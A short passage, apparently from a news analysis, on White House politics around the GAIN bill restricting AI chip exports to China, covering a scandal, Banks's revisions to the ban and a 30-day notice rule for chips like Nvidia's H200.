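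The White House had also stopped fighting as openly. A year earlier its staff had called lawmakers to get GAIN removed, and there is no report of a similar effort in the autumn of 2026. The scandal made such calls riskier, particularly for a president who had helped Huang return to his job. But Banks had made the bill easier for Trump to accept before anyone knew of the scandal, by shortening the ban and describing it as the president's own policy, so the two causes are hard to separate. The bill would restrain Trump through its 30-day notice for chips like the H200, which Nvidia has stopped selling to China.
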